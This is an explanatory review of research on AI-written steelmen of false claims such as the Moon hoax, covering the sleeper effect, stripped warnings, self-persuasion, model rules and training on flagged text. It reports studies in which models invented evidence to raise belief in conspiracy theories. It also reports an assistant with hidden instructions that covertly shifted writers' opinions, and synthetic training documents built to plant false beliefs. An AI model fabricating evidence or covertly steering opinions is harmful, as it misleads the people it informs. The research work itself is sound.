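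The results show no sign of general doubt. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, so the gap between ratings of true and false claims widened only because participants rated false claims lower. A simple difference like this can mislead, but a measure based on ranking also improved. The chance that a participant rated a random true claim above a random false one rose from 76 to 80 per cent, which was just statistically significant before any correction for the number of tests.

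Several details make the gain on unfamiliar claims less certain. Participants were asked after the briefing how familiar they were with the claims, so the briefing may have influenced their answers. About 85 per cent of people finished the two treatments that taught strategies, compared with 92 per cent for the others, so those who finished the strategy treatments may have been more motivated. Participants' explanations for their ratings also give little sign that the briefing worked by helping them recognise strategies. Even after the full briefing, they named a strategy in only 4.1 per cent of their explanations for ratings of false claims, up from 1.3 per cent without it.

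AI models reacted more strongly than people, and one showed the problem the caution was meant to prevent. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model playing ordinary Americans, received only the list of strategies, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims did not fall. Adding the caution reversed this, and the model then separated true claims from false ones much better than it had with no briefing. The strategies alone did not reduce human participants' belief in true claims.

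### None of these treatments is a steelman

These treatments explain or refute falsehoods rather than argue for them at full strength. The videos use comic examples that nobody would believe. The briefing describes strategies and applies them to three claims. In the election experiment, the treatment included the rumour only so that the text or chatbot could answer it. Even if all the favourable results are right, they show that explaining a falsehood can help, but they are not evidence that making a persuasive case for it would.

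The election experiment partly bears on the question of a refuted steelman. People in the treatment group read a refutation and then articles reporting the rumours, and they believed the rumours less than people who read the articles without a refutation. This supports putting a refutation first when readers are going to see the argument anyway. But no group read the refutation alone, so the experiment can't show whether the articles did any damage that the refutation failed to prevent. The articles were also short reports of allegations, which are easier to answer than the best case a current model could write.

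Technique-based training has a further weakness against a steelman, because an honest writer avoids most of the techniques it covers. The Moon text contains no scapegoating or insults, and the rivalry with the Soviet Union and the absence of stars in the photographs are both real. A viewer of the five videos would find little in it to object to, and might even take its calm tone as a sign of reliability. The closest match is one of the European election videos, about information taken out of context. The argument about the stars takes the photographs out of context by omitting the camera's exposure time, but a viewer who knows that context can be missing still has to find out what it is.

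To test whether a refuted steelman improves judgement, a study would need to ask readers about true statements that sound like evidence that the Moon landings were faked, such as that NASA probably erased the original tapes of the first Moon walk. Readers who have learned to judge such arguments should accept this statement and still reject the hoax claim, while readers who have only learned to distrust anything a hoax believer might bring up will reject both. Both groups would get the same score on a questionnaire that asks only about the hoax claim.

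## What remains when the warning is forgotten or cut off

Someone who has just finished the Moon text remembers the argument, the warning and the refutation. A month later, she may still remember that the photographs show no stars but have forgotten why that proves nothing. If she sends a friend only the argument, the friend sees neither the warning nor the refutation.

### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions after the army showed some of them a propaganda film. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was wider after nine weeks than after five days. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces to this result the study of the *sleeper effect*, in which a message gains influence over time because people lose track of their reason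 for discounting it. That reason, called a *discounting cue*, can be an untrustworthy source or a notice that the conclusion is false.

Hovland's group first thought that people forgot the source. But in later experiments, participants could still name the untrustworthy sources at the follow-up, so the group proposed instead that people stop associating the message with its source. On this account, someone who thinks about the Moon photographs a month later recalls the black sky but not the notice, though she would remember the notice if asked. Other researchers later suggested that the message and the cue act like two opposing messages that fade at different speeds, with the later one fading faster.

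If people have only forgotten the link between a message and its source, a reminder should restore their doubt. In an experiment by Kelman and Hovland, agreement with a message from a distrusted source fell by 0.21 standard deviations over time when the researchers reminded participants of the source just before the second test, and rose by 0.11 when they did not. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error around each figure is larger than the figure.

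Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 sets of results. Most participants were students, the messages averaged about 500 words, and the first follow-up came 18 days later on average. Agreement with the message rose over time by *d* = 0.08 among people who had received a discounting cue, and by the same amount among people who had read no message. On average, then, there was no *absolute* sleeper effect (a real increase in persuasion). But agreement fell by about 0.21 among people who had thought the source credible. The discounted messages therefore kept their influence while the trusted ones lost some of theirs, which researchers call a *relative* sleeper effect. The cues had also never cancelled the messages completely, since people who had read a discounted message agreed with it more than people who had read nothing, by 0.19 standard deviations immediately and about 0.3 at the follow-up.

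An absolute effect did appear when the cue came after the message and people had the ability or motivation to think about the message, for example because the subject mattered to them. Agreement rose by 0.25 in those conditions. The increase was also larger where the cue had suppressed the message more completely at first, though some of that pattern may be regression to the mean.

One experiment in the meta-analysis closely resembles a flagged steelman. In 1978, Gruder and colleagues gave people an argument followed by a notice that its conclusion was false, a statement designed to provoke resistance, or both. The table gives the results in standard deviations, and its last column is the sum of the two before it.

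| What followed the argument | Persuasion right after reading | Change by the follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the conclusion was false | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| Notice that repeated the conclusion and called it wrong | 0.15 | +0.23 | 0.38 |
| Provoking statement | 0.34 | +0.17 | 0.51 |
| Provoking statement and notice | 0.07 | +0.44 | 0.51 |
| Provoking statement and notice that repeated the conclusion | −0.02 | +0.39 | 0.37 |

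The combined cues eliminated the argument's effect at first, while the plain notice left much of it in place. By the follow-up, all five groups were in roughly the same position. The totals are approximate, because the two columns may rest on different standard deviations and neither accounts for drift among people who read nothing. But they suggest that the strongest cues only delayed the argument's effect. Between 0.5 and 6 per cent of the readers could recall the cue. The study dealt with policy questions such as a four-day working week, so readers who forgot the cue had no well-known fact to rely on instead.

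A warning cue seems to last longer when it comes before the argument than when it comes after. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 16 experiments, followed by a repeat of the one by Gruder and colleagues. In the repeat, when the cue came last, agreement rose by 0.23 after a 300-word argument and by 0.30 after a 1,000-word one. When the same kind of cue came first, agreement fell by 0.08.

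A refutation has to come after the argument it answers, where its effect is less durable. But it also gives readers an explanation to remember, such as how camera exposure works, and the sleeper effect literature provides little evidence on texts of that kind. Of the 72 data sets, 96 per cent used one-sided messages, and 71 per cent of the cues concerned only the credibility of the source. Two data sets tested reservations written into the message itself, much like stating the missing step inside the Moon argument. Agreement changed by −0.09 in one and +0.24 in the other, but the margins of error were about 0.6, too large to show whether agreement rose or fell.

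Newer evidence on false news is less complete. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes five studies in which sensational openings made people doubt related arguments at first. Belief later recovered, and both changes were medium-sized. If they were about equal, the sensational wording made little difference in the end. The cue came at the start of the headline, and based on the older experiments, a cue there should not produce a sleeper effect. The position of a cue may therefore matter less in a single sentence than in a long argument. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) applies the same idea to "disputed" tags on fake news and reports that they helped only briefly before partisan bias returned.

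### How fast each part fades

Forgetting makes a refuted steelman harmful only if the refutation fades from memory faster than the argument. No experiment seems to have tracked both in the same readers for weeks, so the comparison has to draw on separate studies.

The most detailed evidence on refutations comes from Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. In one of their five experiments, which had 11,759 participants in total, people read either a text defending the scientific consensus on climate change or an unrelated text. They then saw the misleading petition that van der Linden and colleagues had used, either immediately or after a delay. Among those who saw the petition immediately, people who had read the unrelated text lowered their estimate of agreement among scientists from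 84 to 80 per cent, while people who had read the defence raised theirs from 85 to 92. The advantage of reading the defence was *d* = 0.74 at first, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. People who read it again on day 8 had an advantage of 0.48 on day 29, but this was not reliably better than reading it once.

The effect of the *Bad News* game shrank from 0.78 to 0.24 within nine days and was no longer reliable. A short video about emotional language had a longer-lasting effect on people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, measured at 0.30 at first and 0.23 after 29 days. The 0.23 may overstate the video's own effect, because Maertens and colleagues found that questioning people straight after an inoculation also works as a booster. They also write that the effects of videos without a booster lost statistical reliability within two weeks, which is hard to reconcile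 with the 29-day result.

They then compared different boosters, given about nine days after people first saw the video. With a second video that repeated how to spot the technique, the effect on day 29 was 0.44, larger than it had been at the start. With one that only reminded people of the threat, it was 0.26, hardly more than with no booster. What people remembered of the lesson predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt to resist. Protection also faded fastest in the first days, as memories do, whereas McGuire had expected it to grow at first. This suggests that a short, memorable explanation in a chatbot's refutation would protect readers better than a stern warning.

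*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple "accuracy reminders" also made the effects of ordinary corrections last considerably longer. A chatbot could give such a reminder if the user returned to the subject, but it could not remind people the user had forwarded the text to.

A correction can also weaken when no one remembers the argument it answered. In the experiments on standalone denials, Prike and colleagues found that people relied on the false explanations considerably more after a week, even when they had seen them only in denials. The researchers suggest that as people forgot the report, they fell back on what seemed plausible. If so, a false claim that sounds likely would regain influence on its own, but the Moon hoax would do so only among people who already found it likely.

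The effects of AI persuasion also fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation about a British policy question. The AI models had moved their opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. Human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had moved opinions by 7.3 points, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The AI effects did not fade faster than the human ones, though the researchers had reason to expect they would, since the models' long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to argue back.

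The table compares these follow-ups with some from earlier sections. Each percentage is the later effect divided by the immediate one.

| What people received | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| "FALSE" mark on a trivia claim (Ecker and colleagues) | 1 week | 16% |
| AI-written refutation of election rumours (Linegar and colleagues) | 1–3 weeks | 63% |
| Text defending the climate consensus (Maertens and colleagues) | 8 days | 52% |
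| The same text | 29 days | 38% |
| The same text, read again on day 8 | 29 days | 64% |
| *Bad News* game | 9 days | 31% |
| Video about emotional language | 29 days | 78% |
| The same video and a memory booster | 29 days | 149% |
| AI conversation about politics (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI conversation about politics (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |

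Over a month, the effect of the climate text shrank about as much as the effect of an AI conversation. If an argument and its refutation fade at the same rate, their combined effect shrinks but doesn't change direction, so readers who ended up less convinced of the hoax stay slightly less convinced. A label seems to fade much faster than an argument, so a text with only a label is more likely to become persuasive later.

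The comparison is loose because the studies measured different things and both experiments on AI persuasion concerned political opinions. Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who gave up a conspiracy theory after talking with an AI model had not returned to it two months later. Nobody has published a comparable follow-up of people who came to believe one this way, and researchers correct such participants straight away for ethical reasons.

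### When the argument travels without its flag

Cutting off the warning has the same result as forgetting it, except that the effect is immediate and reaches people who never saw the warning. This is easy to do with a typical chatbot reply, which puts the argument in one block between the warning and the refutation. Someone who copies only that block, or captures it in a single phone screenshot, may leave out the rest without meaning to deceive anyone.

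Nobody seems to have measured how often warnings survive when people copy, screenshot or summarise a chatbot's reply. The nearest evidence concerns speech. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) had people listen to economic forecasts and pass them on in voice messages. Other participants heard either the original recordings or the retellings, and were paid to report their beliefs accurately. They found that retelling weakened information about a forecast's reliability more than twice as much as it weakened the forecast itself, and the pattern held under several ways of paying the speakers.

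A complete copy of a text keeps the warning, but people often describe what they have read instead, and the experiment suggests what they leave out. A user who tells friends about the Moon text is likely to mention the missing stars but not that the text called the argument misleading. A refutation might survive retelling better than a remark about reliability, because "the camera exposure was too short" is a fact people can repeat, though the forecasts did not test this.

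People may also be reluctant to pass such arguments on. In the mock posts that Costello and colleagues collected, the share of participants who would publicly support their conspiracy theory rose by about nine percentage points after either Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 had argued for it, but neither increase was statistically reliable. Participants wrote those posts in their own words and used their own judgement, which commits them to much more than sending a friend a clever argument that a machine wrote.

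### How much loss cancels the benefit

The corrective conversations make it possible to estimate how many readers can miss the refutation before the average reader ends up more convinced of the false claim. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief rose by 11.9 points after the argument and ended 3.2 points below its starting level after the correction. Suppose a share *s* of all readers sees only the argument and everyone else also sees the correction. Then

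average change in belief = 11.9*s* − 3.2(1 − *s*)

This is above zero when *s* exceeds 3.2 ÷ (3.2 + 11.9), or about 21 per cent. With the first experiment's figures of 13.6 and 5.8, the threshold is about 30 per cent.

A few careless users can be enough to push the share past a threshold, because it is a share of readers, not copies. If 100 people ask for the argument and ten of them each post it without the refutation to five other people, 50 of the 150 readers see only the argument. That is a third, which is above both thresholds.

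Forgetting fits into the same calculation. In the second experiment, the correction lowered belief by 11.9 + 3.2 = 15.1 points. If a share *p* of the argument's effect and a share *q* of the correction's effect remain after some time, then

average change in belief = 11.9*p* − 15.1*q*(1 − *s*)

The average change in belief is above zero when (1 − *s*) × *q* ÷ *p* is below 11.9 ÷ 15.1, or about 0.79. Two losses that are each too small to bring the value below 0.79 can do so together. If 10 per cent of readers never see the correction and it lasts only 85 per cent as well as the argument, the result is 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77, and the average reader has become slightly more inclined to believe the claim.

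These thresholds depend on assumptions that may well be wrong, most importantly that an ordinary refutation works as well as the correction in the experiment, which came with an admission that the first model had misled people. If a refutation only returned belief to its starting level, the threshold would be zero, and every reader who saw only the argument would raise the average. More persuasive models also lower the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when allowed to invent evidence. If a correction still left readers 3.2 points below their starting level, the threshold would be 12 per cent of readers seeing only the model's argument.

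Other assumptions make the thresholds too low. The participants discussed a theory of their own choosing, whereas a forwarded text is not written for the person who receives it. An honest steelman also persuades less than an argument with invented evidence. If the steelman raised belief by 7.8 points in conversation, and a single message had two thirds of that effect, the message would add 5.2 points and the threshold would be 38 per cent. The participants were also undecided, while many people who see the Moon argument are not. Some will see it on a forum where others reply with the explanation about exposure times, which restores part of what the sender removed.

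The calculation also counts a return to the starting level of belief as no net harm. This is lenient because people who heard only the case against their theory ended up less convinced of it than people who heard the argument for it and the correction.

### AI models trained on flagged text

Chatbots' replies end up on web pages, which companies use to train new models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that a flag often fails in this setting too, even though a program, unlike a human reader, does not skim or crop a document by itself.

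Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 AI-written documents that all supported one invented claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to a rival league in 2022) to absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). After training on documents without a warning, the model usually answered questions as if the plausible claims were true. It also applied them in related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them.

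In a further test, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified which parts were false. Both versions weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised the notice and called the documents false. Evidently, a model can interpret a notice when asked and still not take it into account during training. This failure to learn that a claim is false from text that marks it as false is now known as *negation neglect*.

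One method did prevent a model from repeating the false facts in its training data. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had linked the false facts to role-play without changing the model's ordinary answers. The same instruction helped less when it was placed at the top of documents instead of in conversations. A steelman kept together with the user's request might therefore do less harm as training data than the same text under a disclaimer, but nobody has tested this on steelmen.

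The experiment exaggerates the danger from any single text, because it used tens of thousands of documents about one fact and few false claims will have that many steelmen. It also tested notices rather than refutations, and even the longer version marked the false parts without explaining what was wrong with them. The Moon hoax contradicts so much other training material that it probably belongs with the absurd facts, on which the notices worked. The greater risk is a false claim that is plausible and obscure, since the training data contain little that contradicts it.

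## Readers who ask for the argument or help to write it

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose who read an argument and which side it took. But a chatbot's steelman is usually read first by the person who asked for it. These people may differ from the general public, since some want practice for a debate and others already half believe the claim. They may also work on the argument themselves, by suggesting points, rewriting paragraphs or delivering it as a speech, and people who argue for a position tend to move towards it.

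### What arguing does to the arguer

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes a 1954 experiment by the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King. People who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved further towards that view than people who only heard a speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments, but Festinger and Carlsmith found the evidence for this explanation inconclusive.

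Later researchers suggested more specific reasons. Someone who has to defend a side may look only for points that support it, remember those points better, and trust them more because they are her own. She may also choose the points she personally finds convincing. If so, a user who types one sentence and reads the reply does little to persuade herself, because the model does the searching and choosing, while a user who works through several drafts does more.

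Festinger and Carlsmith had a different explanation, the theory of *cognitive dissonance*. According to this theory, saying something one doesn't believe is uncomfortable, and people without a good excuse for it relieve the discomfort by changing their minds. They gave students an hour of dull tasks, such as turning pegs, then paid some of them 1 or 20 dollars to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, students who got one dollar later rated the tasks at +1.35 for enjoyment on average, compared with −0.05 for those who got 20 dollars and −0.45 for those who had not praised the tasks. A debater whose coach made her argue that the Moon landings were faked has a good excuse, so by this theory she should be fairly unlikely to come to believe it.

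A much larger experiment casts doubt on this reassurance. In 2024, Vaidis, Sleegers and their colleagues reported results from 39 laboratories, which had recruited 4,898 students. In most laboratories, two groups spent up to five minutes writing arguments for higher tuition fees, which most students opposed. The researchers simply told one group to write the arguments, and told the other it was free to refuse. A third group proposed other topics for the university to look into. Support for the policy, on a scale from 1 to 9, averaged 2.66 among students given no choice, 2.60 among those free to refuse and 2.14 among those who proposed other topics.

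Freedom to refuse therefore made no difference, although dissonance theorists had long considered it essential. Among the students who could refuse, those who felt more uncomfortable while writing ended up less favourable to the policy. The experiment didn't vary payment, so it can't show whether a large reward protects people from being persuaded by the arguments they write. Writing the arguments did shift opinion, by the equivalent of about 6 points on a 0–100 scale, though the average student still firmly opposed higher fees. That shift is close to the 7.8 points estimated earlier for an honest AI argument in conversation, but the two figures concern very different subjects.

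The replication had no group that read someone else's arguments, so it can't show that writing persuades more than reading does. Other evidence is mixed. In *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, Sarup (1981) found that improvising an argument had more effect than passive exposure only on important issues. In another experiment, improvising changed attitudes more than reading did only when people were told to think of counterarguments, perhaps because speaking for a side leaves little attention for objections. Argyle (2025) found that interacting with an AI about a political argument persuaded people little more than a single generic message did.

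### Explaining a finding that turns out to be invented

Reasons that people produce themselves can also outlast the evidence that prompted them, which psychologists call *belief perseverance*. In two experiments in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), researchers told participants that they had done well or badly at an unfamiliar task, then revealed that these results had been fixed in advance. Many participants still judged their ability by the fake results.

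Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether writing an explanation makes this worse. Students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, and saw each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the rest. In the second experiment, some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern, and most learned afterwards that the researchers had invented both cases and did not know the true relationship.

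Finally, the students estimated the percentage of risky answers that good and bad firefighters would give to five new questions. The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones.

| What students did and learned | Had read that the risk-taker succeeded | Had read that the cautious man succeeded | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote no explanation, still believed the cases | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
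| Wrote an explanation, then learned the cases were invented | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Wrote no explanation, then learned the cases were invented | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The gap would have been close to zero if students had disregarded the invented cases. After they learned that the cases were fake, about 45 per cent of it remained among students who had not explained the relationship, and about 84 per cent among those who had. The students understood what the researchers had told them, but considered it irrelevant because the relationship now seemed obviously true. One who had read about the successful risk-taker warned that the experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of the opposite, but half the participants had just read evidence for the opposite, and many of them believed it.

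Each group in the table had only ten students per version, so the percentages are rough. No group wrote an explanation without then receiving the correction, so writing may have strengthened the belief beforehand instead of making it harder to correct. Either way, the writer would end up more convinced. The students also had no well-known truth to return to, as most people do with the Moon landings.

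The experiment shows why a flag may not be enough for someone who helped build an argument. The students learned that their evidence was worthless, but nobody challenged the reasons they had thought of, such as that a good firefighter must brave danger to save people. In the first experiment, students who had written a general reason kept more of their belief than those who had only restated the two cases. The second experiment did not reliably confirm this difference. A user who has worked out why the American government needed to beat the Soviet Union may similarly keep believing that story after learning about camera exposure, so the refutation has to answer the story separately.

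The debunking meta-analysis described earlier fits this result, since misinformation persisted more where people had generated their own reasons for it.

### Considering the opposite

If explaining a claim entrenches belief in it, explaining the opposite claim might weaken that belief. Anderson and colleagues proposed having people either explain the opposite relationship after the correction or list possible reasons for both relationships before seeing any evidence. Anderson later tested both methods in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, and both reduced belief perseverance.

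In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies with opposite results. Students told to be fair and unbiased still rated the study that supported their view as the better one. Another group got a more specific instruction, to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if it had found the opposite, and this largely removed the bias.

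Corrections may also work better when readers make the same effort. Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* reports that, in the same meta-analysis, debunking worked better and misinformation persisted less when the audience thought of reasons why the original information was wrong. This comparison was between studies, so other differences among them could explain the result. But it suggests that, before giving the answer, a chatbot could ask the user why a camera set for sunlit ground might miss the stars.

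Asking for a steelman, the best case for the other side, is a way of considering the opposite, but whether it brings a reader closer to the truth depends on what she already believes. If she is certain that the Moon landings happened, reading the case for the hoax can only make her less certain of something true, though she may better understand why people believe it. For someone who already leans towards the hoax, the opposite is the refutation, so when he asks for the case in favour, he is asking for more of what he already thinks. The research supports giving him both the case and its refutation, provided that he thinks about the refutation.

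### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

AI models now help people write their own arguments as well as supplying finished ones. In an early experiment, researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

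Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without its help and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from it, so they had not simply accepted its text to finish sooner. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

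Few participants noticed that the assistant favoured one side. Only 10 per cent of those who shared its view found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. The essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If its arguments had won people over one by one, the lean should have grown as they wrote. The researchers think the suggestions worked partly by changing what people thought about.

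A later study of autocomplete suggestions on several social issues found larger changes. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They also moved among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so using the assistant's words can't be the whole explanation.

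Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that attitudes shifted even though the team had warned some participants beforehand, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased. In Orchinik and Rand's chatbot experiment, by contrast, a mild warning considerably reduced persuasion. One possible reason is that people can easily identify and resist a chatbot's argument, but may mistake a suggestion that appears halfway through their own sentence for their own idea. A warning given afterwards has the further problem that the writer already regards the reasons in her essay as her own. The two studies differed in too many other ways to show whether this explains the different results.

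Someone who asks for a steelman knows which side the model is taking, which gives her an advantage over these writers. She loses some of that advantage if she drafts the argument with the model's help. The writing experiments also concerned opinions on which people can reasonably disagree. A suggestion that the Moon landings were fake would be much easier to notice than one about the benefits of social media, at least for people who believe the landings happened.

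### Playing the propagandist

In *Bad News*, players take the part of someone who spreads misinformation and try to attract followers, which looks dangerous in light of these experiments. Researchers call this *active inoculation* because people practise the techniques instead of reading about them. As described earlier, researchers disagree about whether the games improve judgement or only increase doubt. Either result is surprising if advocating something makes people believe it.

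The difference may come from what people have to explain to themselves. Anderson's students asked why risk-takers would make good firefighters, and their answers gave them reasons to believe it. A player of *Bad News* asks why a frightening headline attracts followers, and the answer is a reason to distrust such headlines, not a reason to believe the claim in one. The game also presents the player's character as a manipulator, so the player doesn't need to find the case convincing, whereas a debater or a student writing about tuition fees has to look for arguments that a sensible person could accept.

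Players also invent fewer arguments, and inventing them seems to drive self-persuasion. They mostly choose between ready-made posts, whereas Janis and King's speakers had to come up with their own arguments.

The game studies and the self-persuasion experiments also measured different things. Researchers usually tested players on other people's posts, while the self-persuasion experiments measured belief in the position participants had defended. A player could become more suspicious of fake news in general and slightly more inclined to believe the story she had spread, and a test on other posts would detect only the increased suspicion.

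If this account is right, the wording of a request matters. A user who asks how a hoax believer would use the Moon photographs to win over an audience will be thinking about persuasion, while one who asks for the strongest reasons to believe the photographs are fake will be thinking about whether NASA faked them. The two replies could contain the same facts about the black sky and the crooked shadows, but no known experiment has compared them.

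### Who asks

People might request a one-sided argument for a false claim for many reasons. A debater needs practice, a teacher wants an example for a class to critique, or a novelist is writing a character who believes the claim. Others have doubts and want to see whether they are justified, or want propaganda to post. Almost nothing is known about how common each reason is. OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use, published in 2025, put requests for arguments in the same category as requests for summaries. Even a separate count would combine arguments for higher taxes with arguments that the Moon landings were faked, and it would not show why people wanted them.

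The best-documented users are researchers such as Spearing and colleagues, who needed misleading material for their experiments. Their example shows that some requests are legitimate, but not that such requests are typical.

A person's stated reason for asking is imperfect evidence of their motive. Someone who half believes the Moon landings were faked may say he is preparing for a debate because that is less embarrassing, and a propagandist has good reason to lie. People can also have more than one motive. A student may choose the Moon hoax for her debate because she has started to wonder whether the landings happened.

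The missing information matters because the average effect on people who ask depends heavily on how many of them are undecided. Suppose an honest steelman raises belief by 7.8 points among undecided people and has no effect on anyone else. If one requester in ten is undecided, the average rise is 0.78 points. If half are, it is 3.9 points. Costello and colleagues studied undecided people, so their results may greatly exaggerate the effect on debaters and novelists.

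Random assignment makes those experiments reliable, but it also means that the participants didn't choose to ask for the argument. Nor did the students who could refuse to write about tuition fees, since nearly all of them simply agreed to a task that someone else had set. A closer test would recruit people who had already decided to ask a chatbot for such an argument, record their reasons and their belief in the claim, and randomly give some of them the steelman with its refutation and others the refutation alone.

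Even that test would miss most of the harm from propagandists. Someone who requests the Moon argument to post it may not change his own mind, and the beliefs that matter are those of people who read the post without having asked for the argument.

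## What the evidence implies for the rules AI models follow

A developer who writes rules for a chatbot doesn't know who will ask for the Moon argument or who will read it afterwards, but still has to decide whether the chatbot should write it and what to attach to it.

### OpenAI's rules on arguing a side

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI updated it on October 29, 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The rules are now based on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

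Honesty and support for human agency don't settle how a model should respond to a request for the best case that NASA faked the Moon landings. Honesty here means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, but a persuasive text written for a user isn't obviously a statement of what the model knows. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which could be a reason to write the argument or a reason to attach the refutation.

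An earlier version, from October 2025, included examples closer to the Moon request. Many may still apply, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new rules similar to the old ones in philosophy and practice. He comments separately on the rules about lying and about picking a side, so OpenAI may have changed some details there.

In the October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from the evidence, and to fulfil most requests to argue for any position on a spectrum of opinion. If a user asked for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model was to write it without a caveat, and a refusal that brought up the opposing case counted as a violation. If a user asked for one that Stalin was a good leader, the model was to write it but open by noting that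 his regime had killed millions of people.

The Moon request falls between the rule for factual questions and the rule for opinions. Whether the landings happened is a question of fact, but the user isn't asking that. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. Guidance would help with requests to steelman a discredited claim.

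OpenAI's 2025 rules on lying suggest that it would treat the Moon argument as a performance, at least for the person who asked. By default, the rules barred models from making untrue statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An argument about the missing stars that left out camera exposure would break this rule if the model offered it as its own answer. But users could explicitly override the rule, and OpenAI approved of inventing government statistics for a user writing satire, explaining that a statement isn't a lie if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. This reasoning doesn't cover a friend who receives the Moon argument without seeing the request, because he may well expect it to be true.

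Users could not override some limits. OpenAI barred its models from writing material designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, though they could write persuasive political texts for a general audience. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model is supposed to give him only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be its target. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring adds little to an argument's effect, so this rule probably does more to stop people from exploiting each other's insecurities than to make models less persuasive. OpenAI also barred recruitment material for violent extremists, even with a disclaimer.

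Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A model trained that way probably has more freedom to judge each request on its merits, but outsiders can predict less about its behaviour from the published text.

### How models behave when told to persuade

Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, which is not always how they do behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Model Spec.

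The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), a benchmark from the research organisation FAR.AI, is more specific. It uses one AI model to judge whether another tried to persuade someone of the position it was told to defend. Costello and colleagues applied this judge to their own conversations. The table shows results from their fourth experiment, for conversations in which the researchers told the models to argue for a conspiracy theory and let them invent evidence.

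| Model | Conversations in which it tried to persuade | False statements | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of these conversations and simply refused in 15.6 per cent, so the fall in belief probably came mostly from its counterarguments.

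Claude's statements were false much less often than Grok's or Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. This suggests that a model can be very persuasive without lying as often as Grok and Gemini did. It doesn't show that lying is useless, because the models differ in many other ways.

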